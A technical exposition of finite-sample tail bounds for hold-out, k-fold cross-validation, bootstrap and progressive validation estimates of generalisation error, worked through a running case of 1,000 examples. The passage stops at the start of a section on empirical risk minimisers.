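# Cross-validation and bootstrap estimates of generalisation error: finite-sample tail bounds and their limits

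## What the estimates aim at and how resampling produces them

Cross-validation and the bootstrap estimate a predictive model's generalisation error, which is its error on new data. These resampling methods train a model on part of the available data, measure its error on examples outside that part, usually repeat this with other parts, and average the results. Statisticians and machine learning practitioners rely on them because the generalisation error depends on an unknown distribution, and the error on the training data usually underestimates it.

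Such an estimate is random because it depends on the sample. For some schemes and learners, proved inequalities bound the probability that the estimate is badly wrong at a given finite sample size, while for others there are only large-sample approximations or simulations. The guarantees can be compared using a single case with 1,000 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and at most a 5% chance that the guarantee fails.

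### Risk and training error

The data are n examples z = (x, y), each a feature x with a label or response y, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A model f turns x into a prediction, and a loss ℓ(f, z) measures how bad that prediction is for the example z. In classification the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a fixed model is its expected loss on a fresh example Z from the same distribution:

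R(f) = E[ℓ(f, Z)].

With the 0–1 loss, this is simply the probability of a mistake.

A learning algorithm A takes a data set and returns a model. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, define it for data sets of every size, which resampling requires because it runs the algorithm on fewer than the full n examples. S denotes the whole sample, and A(S) is the model trained on all of it, usually the one that will be used. The empirical risk, or training error, of A(S) is its average loss on S.

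For a model f fixed before anyone looks at the data, the average loss on S is a good estimate of risk because it is a mean of n independent losses, each with expectation R(f). But A(S) depends on S, so its average loss on S can be far from its risk. Suppose a classifier stores all 1,000 training examples in a table, returns the stored label for any x in the table, and predicts 0 for every other x. Suppose also that x varies continuously, so that no value occurs twice, and that the labels are fair coin flips independent of x. The classifier's training error is zero, but every classifier has risk 0.5 on this distribution, and the gap would be the same with a million examples.

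The nearest-neighbour rule, a standard method that copies the label of the closest training point, has the same defect. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, apply it to coin-flip labels, an example they credit to Breiman and colleagues. The training error is 0 and the true error is 0.50, while the leave-one-out cross-validation estimate has expectation 0.50. Training error is less misleading for a learner restricted to a simple class of models, but one must know the class to say how much less, whereas testing on left-out data doesn't require that knowledge.

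### The resampling schemes

Hold-out, the simplest scheme, sets aside some of the examples at random, trains a model on the others, and averages the model's loss on the examples set aside. It requires training only one model, but the estimate uses only a small part of the data and depends on which examples were chosen.

In k-fold cross-validation every example gets a turn as test data:

1. Divide the n examples at random into k folds of m = n/k examples each.
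2. For each fold, train a model on all the data outside it. This is the fold model.
3. Compute the average loss of each fold model on the fold that its training left out.
4. Average the k results.

The number of folds, k, is usually five or ten, though Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2026) note in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* that there is still no principled method for choosing it. Leave-one-out cross-validation takes k = n, so each fold is a single example and the algorithm runs n times. Another option is to leave out every possible set of p examples, but with n = 1,000, even p = 2 requires 499,500 training runs.

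Repeated random splitting takes less computation than trying every subset. One draws a random training set of fixed size, computes the hold-out estimate, repeats this B times and averages the results. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2010) distinguishes repeated learning-testing, in which the B splits all differ, from Monte Carlo cross-validation, in which a split may recur. In both, the number of times an example is used for testing is random and may be zero.

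The bootstrap, which Efron introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* (1979), uses the sample in place of the population. It puts probability 1/n on each observed example and draws n examples from that distribution with replacement, so some examples enter the bootstrap sample several times and others not at all.

The share that enters follows from a short calculation. One draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, and the example gets in with probability

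1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

The probability that a bootstrap sample misses a given example is (1 − 1/n)^n, which tends to 1/e ≈ 0.368 as n grows because n·ln(1 − 1/n) = −1 − 1/(2n) − …. The probability of inclusion therefore tends to 0.632. Convergence is fast, with the probability of missing an example already 0.358 at n = 20. At n = 1,000 it is 0.3677, so a bootstrap sample contains on average about 632 distinct examples and leaves out about 368.

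The examples left out are the out-of-bag examples, and they play the part of the test fold. Testing on all 1,000 would bring back the problem with training error: on coin-flip labels the memorising classifier would be right on the 63.2% it had stored and wrong on half of the others, for an apparent error of about 0.184. To avoid this, Efron and Tibshirani average the loss at each example only over bootstrap samples that lack it, and then average over examples. They used 50 bootstrap samples in their simulations. (The .632 estimators mix this average with the training error, to offset the effect of training on fewer distinct examples.)

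The running case gives the following picture, with 100 examples held out in the hold-out and random-split rows.

| Scheme, n = 1,000 | Models trained | Distinct training examples per model | Times each example is a test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 1 | 900 | 0 or 1 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 900 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| 50 random splits | 50 | 900 | 5 on average |
| 50 bootstrap samples | 50 | about 632 | about 18 on average |

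None of these training sets contains all 1,000 distinct examples, so no scheme here tests the full-sample model directly.

### Three targets

"Generalisation error" can mean any of three quantities. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, point out that it is not uncommon for a paper to propose a confidence interval without stating which one the interval should contain.

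The risk of the full-sample model, R(A(S)), is the error rate of the model trained on the data at hand. It is random because S is random. The algorithm risk, μ(n) = E[R(A(S))], averages this risk over all possible training sets of size n, so it is a fixed number that describes the algorithm rather than any single model. The average risk of the fold models is taken over k models, each trained on n − m examples.

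Which of the three risks matters depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deploying a model wants the risk of that model. A researcher proposing a new algorithm wants the algorithm risk, because they are claiming that it will do well on other data sets too. Luo and Barber observe that researchers may write "Logistic regression performs well on this problem", a statement about an algorithm, but support it with a hold-out test of one fitted model. Hardly anyone wants the average risk of the fold models in itself, but it is the closest of the three to what cross-validation measures, and some proofs cover only this risk.

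Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, connects the quantities in a chain of approximations:

cross-validation estimate → average risk of the fold models → μ(n − m) → μ(n) → risk of the full-sample model.

The gap at the first arrow comes from testing on finitely many examples. The average risk of the fold models differs from μ(n − m) because, depending on the training sets drawn, these particular models may be better or worse than is typical at that size. The gap between μ(n − m) and μ(n) is the change along the learning curve as the training set grows, from 900 to 1,000 examples in the ten-fold case. The gap at the last arrow arises because the full-sample model also depends on the training set drawn and may be better or worse than is typical at its size. Lei controls all of these gaps through stability, which means roughly that small changes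 to the data change the result little.

The gap on the learning curve is often small. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) simulates linear regression with ten features, 90 examples, and training sets of 80. The cross-validated absolute error averaged 0.859, against 0.851 for the models trained on all 90, and this difference was negligible compared with the variation of the estimate itself. But the gap can be large for some algorithms. Lei mentions a function of the data that equals the sample mean when n is even and the mean plus one when n is odd. For a learner built on that pattern, leave-one-out with n = 1,000 would estimate the error of a model trained on an even number of examples by using 1,000 models each trained on an odd number, 999.

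Variation due to the training set is harder to deal with. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for least-squares regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance and squared-error loss, the cross-validation estimate is independent of the fitted model's risk, given the features. This is because the estimate is a function of the residuals and the features, while the risk depends only on the model's coefficients. Given the features, the residuals and coefficients are independent. A low cross-validation error is therefore no sign that this particular fit is better than usual. On average, the estimate is also closer to the mean risk of such fits than to the risk of the fit at hand.

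A guarantee for the full-sample model is still possible. If the estimate and the risk are both within 0.02 of the same constant, they are within 0.04 of each other, whether or not they are correlated. The guarantee therefore depends on how much the risk varies between training sets. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the difference between risk and algorithm risk is negligible for confidence intervals when the learner's risk converges faster than 1/√n, but can be substantial for flexible learners such as random forests with many features.

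### What a tail bound guarantees

A tail bound is a statement of the form

P(|estimate − target| > t) ≤ δ,

valid at a stated n. The probability runs over the draw of the whole sample and over any random splitting, and δ is the failure probability. In the running case, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, and the thing to find is the smallest t that somebody has proved. With t = 0.05, an estimate of 0.20 would come with the statement that the target lies between 0.15 and 0.25, by a method that fails for at most one sample in twenty. A t of 1 or more is worthless, since the losses lie between 0 and 1 anyway. A bound is distribution-free if it holds for every data distribution, given independent examples and bounded loss.

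Unbiasedness is a much weaker property, because being right on average does not limit the size of any single error. A hold-out test on one example is unbiased for the risk of the model it tests, but under the 0–1 loss it returns either 0 or 1, so if the true risk is 0.3 it is off by at least 0.3. Arlot and Celisse show that the expectation of a cross-validation estimate depends only on the size of the training sets. With k folds it is exactly μ(n − m), so the estimate is too high on average for μ(n) whenever the algorithm improves with more data. Most algorithms do, though nearest neighbour may not for some distributions.

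A small mean squared error does limit large misses, though crudely. Chebyshev's inequality turns it into a tail bound:

P(|estimate − target| > t) ≤ (mean squared error)/t².

If a learner ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, with risk p, cross-validation has mean squared error p(1 − p)/n for every k, as Nachum and colleagues note. At n = 1,000 this is at most 0.00025, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.016, and Chebyshev's inequality gives t = 0.071 at δ = 0.05. Making δ a hundred times smaller increases t tenfold, to 0.71. Under an exponential bound of the form 2·exp(−c·n·t²), for some constant c, the same change in δ increases t by only about half, but such a bound requires a stronger assumption. For leave-one-out, Lei bounds the mean squared error when removing one example changes the losses little on average, but needs a worst-case version of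 that condition for an exponential bound.

An asymptotic confidence interval offers a different kind of guarantee. Its coverage, the share of samples in which it contains its target, is proved only in the limit as n grows, and may be well below the nominal level at any given n. Bates and colleagues simulated a penalised logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 features, and computed the usual normal-approximation interval from the cross-validated losses. The interval should have missed the true error 10% of the time, but it did so 31% of the time.

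### One model or several

The discussion so far applies to a single algorithm, chosen without looking at the resampled errors. Cross-validation is also used, probably more often, to compare many candidates and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. A bound that holds for one candidate fixed in advance does not automatically hold for the one selected this way. If each of twenty bounds fails with probability 0.05, the probability that at least one fails can be as high as 1, and the selected candidate is more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too low.

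Choosing between models can also be easier than estimating their risk. If every estimate is too high by the same 0.05, the ranking is still right. So how accurately a method estimates risk and how well it selects models are separate questions.

Whether a choice of settings counts as part of the algorithm depends on whether it happens inside the resampling or after it. An algorithm that tunes its own settings, for instance by an inner cross-validation, still counts as one algorithm if each training run repeats the tuning from scratch on its own training data. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, separated "choice" from "assessment" and noted that assessing a cross-validated choice takes a "two-deep" analysis, with one round of leaving out inside another.

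### From Larson to the first finite-sample bounds

The idea of testing on separate data came out of educational psychology. In 1931 Larson randomly divided a sample to study how much a regression's multiple correlation coefficient shrinks on new cases. Larson wrote that the practical use of a regression equation ordinarily involves "its use with data other than those from which it was derived". By 1951 there was a symposium on the need for cross-validation. Mosteller and Tukey remarked that setting aside each case in turn "squeezes the data almost dry", and Stone credits them with the first clear general statement of this method, leave-one-out, in 1968.

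Stone, Allen and Geisser independently introduced leave-one-out in the mid-1970s, according to Arlot and Celisse, and Geisser proposed k folds to save computation. Until about then, cross-validation had been used only for assessment, and Stone was the first to study leave-one-out as a way to choose a model. Efron introduced the bootstrap in 1979 to approximate the sampling distribution of almost any statistic. One of Efron's first examples was the error rate of a linear classifier, for which the bootstrap did better than leave-one-out.

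Finite-sample guarantees date from the same years. In *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, Rogers and Wagner (1978) proved that, for classifiers that decide from the few training points nearest to x, the mean squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the true error is at most A/n. The constant A depends only on the number of neighbours and the number of classes. The bound holds for every distribution, but the margin it gives is wide. For the single-nearest-neighbour rule at n = 1,000, the mean squared difference is at most about 0.0063, and Chebyshev's inequality then gives t = 0.35 at δ = 0.05.

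A year later, *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates* (Devroye and Wagner, 1979) replaced the Chebyshev step with bounds that fall exponentially in n. The faster rate does not help at n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05. The constants in the exponent are so unfavourable that, even with a single feature, the leave-one-out bound for the nearest-neighbour rule yields no t below 1.

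## The hold-out bound and the concentration inequalities behind it

Hold-out has the simplest guarantee of all the schemes, and that guarantee holds for any learner. In the running case, suppose we train on 800 of the 1,000 examples and test on the other m = 200. The hold-out estimate is the average loss of the trained model f on those 200 examples.

Given the 800 training examples, f is a fixed function, and the test examples are independent draws that were not used to produce it. Its test losses L₁, …, Lₘ, which lie between 0 and 1, are therefore independent and all have expectation R = R(f). Under the 0–1 loss, deciding how many test examples are needed is the same as deciding how many times to flip a biased coin to learn its bias (Seldin, 2025, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*). The argument is the same whether f is a neural network or the table of memorised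 labels from the last section.

### From independence to an exponential bound

Chernoff's method starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative random variable is at least a with probability no greater than its expectation divided by a. Applied to an exponential of the total deviation, it gives for any λ > 0

P(average loss − R ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λmt) · E[e^(λ·Σ(Lᵢ − R))].

The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and because the losses are independent, the expectation of this product is the product of the expectations. We then need to bound only one factor, E[e^(λ(Lᵢ − R))].

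Hoeffding's lemma does this. The variable Lᵢ − R has mean zero and lies between −R and 1 − R, an interval of length 1. The exponential function is convex, so over this interval its graph lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Taking expectations along that line gives

E[e^(λ(Lᵢ − R))] ≤ e^φ(λ), with φ(λ) = −Rλ + ln(1 − R + R·e^λ).

Both φ and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0. The second derivative has the form q(1 − q) for some q between 0 and 1, so it never exceeds 1/4, and Taylor's theorem gives φ(λ) ≤ λ²/8.

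With m such factors the bound becomes exp(mλ²/8 − λmt). It is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2mt²). The same argument works for deviations in the other direction, and adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|hold-out estimate − R| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2mt²).

The right-hand side is the same for every training part, so the inequality also holds when the probability is taken over the whole sample. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi use this conditional argument in *Model Selection and Error Estimation* to turn a hold-out error into a penalty used to choose between model classes.

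Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width

t = √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)).

At δ = 0.05, 200 test examples give t = 0.096, so a hold-out error of 0.20 puts the risk between 0.104 and 0.296. With 100 test examples t would be 0.136, and with 1,000 it would be 0.043. The last figure is a useful benchmark for cross-validation, which tests on all 1,000 examples, though not independently. Because t shrinks only as 1/√m, a half-width of 0.05 takes 738 test examples, and one of 0.01 takes 18,445.

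### Sharper limits when errors are rare

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have, which is 1/4. The loss of a good classifier has a much smaller variance. Hsu (2023) notes in *Some uses of the binomial distribution* that the number of test errors has a binomial distribution, so the test error rate has standard deviation √(R(1 − R)/m). With 200 test examples, this is 0.035 at R = 0.5 but only 0.015 at R = 0.05.

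Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² of a single loss into account. Lugosi (2004), in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities*, proves it by Chernoff's method with a different bound on each factor. For losses between 0 and 1 it reads

P(R − average loss ≥ t) ≤ exp(−mt²/(2σ² + 2t/3)).

When σ² is much smaller than t, the exponent is proportional to mt instead of mt², so the half-width shrinks like 1/m. Solved for t, a closely related inequality of Bennett's gives

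R ≤ average loss + √(2σ²·ln(1/δ)/m) + ln(1/δ)/(3m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. (This is a one-sided limit, with the whole 5% spent on the risk being higher than the limit, hence ln(1/δ) and not ln(2/δ).) If the true error rate is 0.05, then σ² = 0.0475 and the margin at m = 200 is 0.043, half of Hoeffding's one-sided margin of 0.087.

The trouble is that σ² depends on the unknown distribution. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V of the test losses. They first prove that, with high probability, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by no more than √(2·ln(1/δ)/(m − 1)). They then put this into Bennett's inequality and divide the failure probability between the two steps. The result is an empirical Bernstein bound:

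R ≤ average loss + √(2V·ln(2/δ)/m) + 7·ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)).

Everything on the right is observable, but the constant in the last term is seven times as large as in Bennett's version. At m = 200, that term is 0.043 even if all the test losses are equal.

For the 0–1 loss, the Clopper–Pearson limit (1934) comes directly from the binomial distribution, without approximation. If a classifier makes j errors in m tests, the limit is the largest error rate p at which the probability of j or fewer errors is at least δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls this bound "essentially, perfectly tight" and recommends it for reporting classifier performance.

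When a classifier makes no test errors, the exact upper limit on its error rate can be calculated by hand. A classifier with error rate p makes no mistakes on 200 independent test examples with probability (1 − p)²⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.0149, so the one-sided 95% limit is about 1.5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 8.7% for the same data. For m test examples and confidence 1 − δ, the exact limit is approximately ln(1/δ)/m, or roughly 3/m at 95% confidence.

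A bound based on relative entropy lies between Hoeffding's inequality and the exact binomial limit. Seldin gives it as kl(p̂‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, where p̂ is the average test loss and kl(p̂‖R) = p̂·ln(p̂/R) + (1 − p̂)·ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − R)). The upper limit is the largest R that satisfies this inequality, which is found numerically. The bound is never weaker than Hoeffding's inequality and, unlike the exact binomial limit, holds for any losses between 0 and 1.

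With 200 test examples and δ = 0.05, the upper limits on the risk are as follows.

| One-sided upper limit on the risk | No errors | 10 errors (5%) | 40 errors (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.087 | 0.137 | 0.287 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.043 | 0.135 | 0.320 |
| Relative entropy | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.275 |
| Exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.252 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is worse than Hoeffding's at a 20% error rate and hardly better at 5%, so there is little reason to use it for classification on a test set of this size. It is more useful for continuous losses that stay close together. If the 200 losses average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it gives a margin of 0.053, while the relative-entropy bound gives 0.075 because it allows for losses as spread out as zeros and ones.

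A two-sided exact interval is also narrower than Hoeffding's at moderate error rates. In Langford's example of 38 errors in 100 tests, at 90% confidence, Hoeffding's interval is 0.26 to 0.50 and the exact interval is 0.30 to 0.47. The common rule of adding and subtracting two estimated standard deviations fails when a test produces no errors, because the estimated deviation is then zero and so is the width of the interval.

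### Estimates that are not sums of independent losses

A ten-fold estimate with n = 1,000 is also an average of 1,000 losses, but Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to it. Each example is a test point once and a training point for nine of the ten fold models, so it can affect the losses at other examples. Losses within one fold are independent given the other 900 examples, but losses from different folds are dependent, so the step that turned the expectation of a product into a product of expectations fails. Seldin points out that without independence, an average need not even converge to its expectation. Out-of-bag estimates have the same problem, since every example trains some models and tests others.

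The examples themselves are still independent. The cross-validation estimate is a complicated function g(Z₁, …, Zₙ) of them, and several inequalities show that such a function is close to its mean with high probability if no single argument affects its value too much.

McDiarmid's bounded-difference inequality asks for constants c₁, …, cₙ such that replacing the i-th example, whatever the others are, changes g by at most cᵢ. Then

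P(|g − E[g]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2t²/Σcᵢ²).

For a plain average of m losses, every cᵢ is 1/m and the inequality reduces to Hoeffding's. For cross-validation, the constants depend on the learner. In ten-fold cross-validation with n = 1,000, replacing one example changes its own test loss and may also change the nine models trained on it, which can change the losses at 900 other examples. In the worst case the estimate moves by 901/1,000, and with cᵢ = 0.901 for every example the inequality gives t ≈ 39, which is useless. To get t below 1 at δ = 0.05, no replacement may move the estimate by more than about 0.023, and for t = 0.05 the limit is about 0.0012. Whether a learner meets such a condition depends on its stability.

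The condition is strict, because it covers every possible data set, including those that almost never occur. The Efron–Stein inequality needs only an average. Let gᵢ′ be the value of g after an independent draw from the same distribution replaces the i-th example. Then

Var(g) ≤ ½·Σ E[(g − gᵢ′)²].

For sums of independent variables the two sides are equal, so in general one can't improve the inequality.

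Suppose that replacing an example usually changes an estimate by at most 0.001, but with probability one in a million changes it by as much as 1. McDiarmid's inequality then requires cᵢ = 1 and gives no useful bound. In the Efron–Stein sum, each expectation is at most 0.000002, so the variance is at most 0.001, and Chebyshev's inequality gives a deviation bound of t = 0.14 at δ = 0.05.

But a variance bound gives only a Chebyshev bound on the tail. If every change is at most 0.001, McDiarmid's inequality gives t = 0.043, whereas Lugosi's use of Efron–Stein and Chebyshev gives t = 0.10.

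Azuma's inequality is for quantities that unfold in order. It concerns martingale differences D₁, …, Dₙ, random variables that each have expectation zero given everything that came before. They may depend on one another in other ways. If |Dᵢ| ≤ aᵢ for every i, then

P(|ΣDᵢ| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−t²/(2Σaᵢ²)).

The proof uses Chernoff's method again. Because the terms need not be independent, one conditions on the first n − 1 terms, bounds the last factor by Hoeffding's lemma, and works backwards one term at a time.

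McDiarmid's inequality follows from the same argument, applied to the changes in the expected value of g as the examples are revealed one by one. Given the earlier examples, the change Dᵢ from revealing the i-th example lies in an interval of length cᵢ. These changes add up to g − E[g].

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies directly when each example is tested on a model trained only on the examples before it, with a default model for the first. Given the earlier examples, the loss minus that model's risk has expectation zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The average of 1,000 such losses is therefore within 0.043 of the average risk of the 1,000 models, with probability at least 95%. The examples in k-fold cross-validation cannot be ordered this way, because each fold is used to train the models tested on the other folds.

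McDiarmid's inequality and the Efron–Stein inequality both bound the estimate's deviation from its own mean, which is μ(n − m) for k-fold cross-validation. A guarantee for the full-sample model must therefore also bound the last two gaps in Lei's chain.

### What a hold-out costs

The hold-out bound covers only the model trained on 800 examples, so it gives no guarantee for a model later retrained on all 1,000. The definitions in *Aggregated Hold-Out* (Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle, 2019) reflect this difference. After hold-out chooses a learning rule, the model trained on the reduced sample is kept, while after cross-validation the chosen rule is retrained on all the data.

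A larger test set gives a tighter bound but a weaker model. Holding out 500 of the 1,000 examples reduces t from 0.096 to 0.061 but leaves only 500 for training. In Seldin's extreme case, a classifier is trained on one example and will usually predict that example's label everywhere, though its risk can be estimated very well from the other 999. No split is best in general, because the accuracy lost by training on less data depends on the learner and the distribution.

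Maillard and colleagues describe hold-out as quite unstable because it depends on an arbitrary split. The bound already accounts for that variation if the split is random, but not for trying several splits and reporting the best result.

The proof requires that the test examples have no influence on the model. In Langford's words, the learner "must commit to a classifier without knowledge of the test examples". If features are chosen by their correlation with the labels in all 1,000 examples, and 200 are then set aside for testing, this violates the condition even though the learner never trains on those 200.

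Choosing a classifier by its test error also violates the assumption that the classifier is independent of the test data. Seldin describes someone who tests a nearest-neighbour classifier, is unhappy with the result, and then trains a neural network and keeps it because its test error is lower. That test error is no longer an unbiased estimate of the network's generalisation error. If the list of candidates was fixed before the test, a union bound restores a guarantee, but with a wider margin. Otherwise, one needs test examples that nobody has looked at.

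## What k-fold cross-validation guarantees for any learner

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to all 1,000 losses of a ten-fold estimate together, because the fold models share training data. Any two models have 800 of their 900 training examples in common.

For some learners this dependence makes the estimate useless. *Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) describes a classifier that ignores the features and counts the positive labels in its training set. It predicts positive for every x if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that the risk is 0.5 either way. When the whole sample contains an odd number of positives, leaving out a positive example makes the count even, so the fold model predicts positive, and leaving out a negative example keeps the count odd, so the fold model predicts negative. Every prediction is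 correct, and the leave-one-out estimate is 0. When the sample contains an even number of positives, every prediction is wrong and the estimate is 1.

The 1,000 losses are always equal, so averaging them is no more informative than using one, and the estimate differs from the risk by 0.5 on every sample. If the 1,000 losses were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the probability of an error this large below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

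### The bound that survives

Each fold on its own is still a valid hold-out test. Let R̂ᵢ be the average loss of the i-th fold model on its fold, Rᵢ its risk, and Dᵢ = R̂ᵢ − Rᵢ. Given that model's training data, its m = n/k test losses are independent, so Hoeffding's lemma gives, for any λ,

E[e^(λDᵢ)] ≤ e^(λ²/(8m)).

The cross-validation estimate differs from the average risk of the fold models by D̄ = (D₁ + … + Dₖ)/k. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is at most the average of its values:

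e^(λD̄) ≤ (e^(λD₁) + … + e^(λDₖ))/k.

Now take expectations. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations even when the terms are dependent, so E[e^(λD̄)] is also at most e^(λ²/(8m)), the same limit as for a single fold. Markov's inequality with λ = 4mt, applied in both directions, then gives

P(|cross-validation estimate − average risk of the fold models| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2(n/k)t²).

This bound, from Blum and colleagues, is distribution-free and holds for every learner. Its half-width is t = √(k·ln(2/δ)/(2n)). In the running example, that is 0.136 for ten folds and 0.096 for five. For leave-one-out it is 1.36, which guarantees nothing because two error rates can differ by at most 1.

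The argument holds even when the test sets overlap. Cornec (2010), in *Concentration inequalities of the cross-validation estimator for Empirical Risk Minimiser*, applies it to a general family of schemes that includes leaving out every possible subset of a given size. The bound depends only on the number of examples tested per split, so with 100 test examples per split it is 0.136 for both 50 and 5,000 random splits.

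One could also apply Hoeffding's inequality to each fold separately and add up the failure probabilities, as Bax and Kooti (2016) do in *Ensemble Validation* for a set of classifiers with separate validation data. With ten folds this gives t = 0.173, which is wider than the bound from the convexity argument. But it holds for every fold model at once, so it remains valid if one keeps the fold model with the lowest test error.

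### Why the bound gets worse with more folds

Jensen's inequality is an equality when all the Dᵢ are equal. The bound therefore has to allow for folds that all miss by the same amount in the same direction, in which case averaging them gains nothing. For a learner that ignores the order of its examples, the variance of the average is

Var(D̄) = Var(D₁)/k + (1 − 1/k)·Cov(D₁, D₂).

The average error over ten folds has a tenth of the variance of a single fold's error if the folds are uncorrelated, but the same variance if they are perfectly correlated. A bound for any learner has to allow for perfect correlation, which the counting classifier shows can occur. The problem is not limited to leave-one-out. *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error* (Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger, 2025) constructs a learner for any number of folds whose cross-validation estimate is no more accurate than a single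 fold's, up to a constant factor.

With two folds t is only 0.061, but the target is the average risk of two models trained on 500 examples each. Practitioners often prefer ten folds to two because more folds bring the training sets closer to the full 1,000 examples, which for most learners brings the target closer to the risk of the model they will use. The bound does not measure that gap, so minimising t over k would be a poor way to choose the number of folds. Nachum and colleagues show that no k is best for all learners, because some need nearly all the data to find the right model, while for others the covariance between folds is the main source of error.

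### A predictor that has the average risk

The average risk of the k fold models is also the risk of a deployable predictor that picks one of them at random for each new x and returns that model's prediction. Blum and colleagues call this predictor the k-fold hypothesis, and their results concern its risk.

In their main theorem, Blum and colleagues prove that, for every j ≥ 1, the expected j-th power of the absolute error is no larger for k-fold cross-validation than for a hold-out test on a single fold of n/k examples. The proof repeats the convexity argument with |x|^j in place of the exponential. For j ≥ 2 and 2 < k < n, the k-fold value is strictly smaller if the example space is finite, the learner ignores the order of its examples, and the hold-out estimate is not always exactly right. Equality would require all the Dᵢ to be equal on every possible sample. By swapping single examples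 between folds, they show that this could happen only if every fold estimate were exactly right.

The theorem excludes k = n because of learners like the counting classifier. Equality is also possible at k = 2. In the paper's example, the inputs are integers, every true label is 0, and the loss is the distance between prediction and label. The learner finds the share p of even numbers in its training data, then predicts p for even numbers and 1 − p for odd ones. Its risk is always 0.5, and its two fold errors are always equal, so the second fold adds no information.

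Smaller moments do not make every tail probability smaller. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.01, an estimate of that probability from one flip is off by more than 0.05 only if the flip is heads, which has probability 1%. An average of ten flips is off by more than 0.05 if any of them is heads, which has probability 9.6%, even though the average has lower variance. The theorem also doesn't quantify the improvement, and Blum and colleagues left that question open.

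Averaging the fold models' predictions avoids deploying a predictor that answers at random, which few people would want. For convex losses, such as squared error, the averaged predictor's risk is at most the average risk of the fold models, which is the random predictor's risk. The two risks are equal if the labels are 0 or 1, the predictions lie between 0 and 1, and the loss is the absolute difference between label and prediction. *Estimating Subagging by cross-validation* (Cornec, 2010) uses the inequality for convex losses to bound the averaged predictor's risk from above. For any learner, with ten folds, n = 1,000 and a convex loss between 0 and 1, that risk is at most the cross-validation estimate plus 0.122, with probability at least 95%.

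The natural way to combine classifiers that output only labels is a majority vote. In a two-class problem, the vote can be wrong at x only if at least half the fold models are wrong there, so its risk is at most twice their average risk. The factor of two makes the guarantee much weaker, though in practice voting often lowers the error.

### Progressive validation

Blum and colleagues also propose a scheme that avoids the factor k by never testing a model on an example that came before its training data ended:

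1. Set aside m examples in a fixed order and train a model on the others.
2. Test the model on the next example in the order.
3. Add that example to the training set and retrain.
4. Repeat until all m examples have served as tests, then average the m losses.

Each loss minus the current model's risk is a martingale difference, so the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies. The average loss therefore differs from the average risk of the m models by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2mt²), the same bound as for a hold-out set of m points.

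In the running case with m = 200, progressive validation has t = 0.096, and its models train on between 800 and 999 examples, about 900 on average. Ten-fold cross-validation also trains each model on 900 examples, but its t is larger, at 0.136. Progressive validation needs 200 training runs instead of ten, which hardly matters if the learner can update its model with little computation.

| Scheme, n = 1,000 | Half-width t at δ = 0.05 | Training examples of the models whose average risk is the target |
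|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, 100 tested | 0.136 | 900 (one model) |
| 2-fold | 0.061 | 500 |
| 5-fold | 0.096 | 800 |
| 10-fold | 0.136 | 900 |
| 20-fold | 0.192 | 950 |
| Leave-one-out | none | 999 |
| Progressive, 100 tested | 0.136 | 900 to 999 |
| Progressive, 200 tested | 0.096 | 800 to 999 |

Blum and colleagues prove a slightly stronger result for the mean squared error. By this measure, the progressive estimate is at least as accurate as a test of the same random mixture of models on m new examples, though their argument does not extend to higher moments. They also tried the method on a synthetic problem in which one binary feature determines the label and the learner takes a vote among the features that the data have not ruled out. Progressive validation with 15 examples in total produced a better predictor and a better estimate of its error than hold-out with 19.

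The same argument is now standard in online learning, where a model updates after every example. For convex losses, averaging the parameters of all the successive models gives a single model whose risk is no higher than their average risk. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives a bound of this kind by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, with margin √(2·ln(1/δ)/T) after T examples, which is 0.077 for T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

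### Learners that minimise training error

None of the bounds so far covers the model trained on all the data. Bounds that do cover it hold only for certain learners. The best known are for empirical risk minimisers (ERMs), which choose a classifier with the lowest training error in a fixed class.

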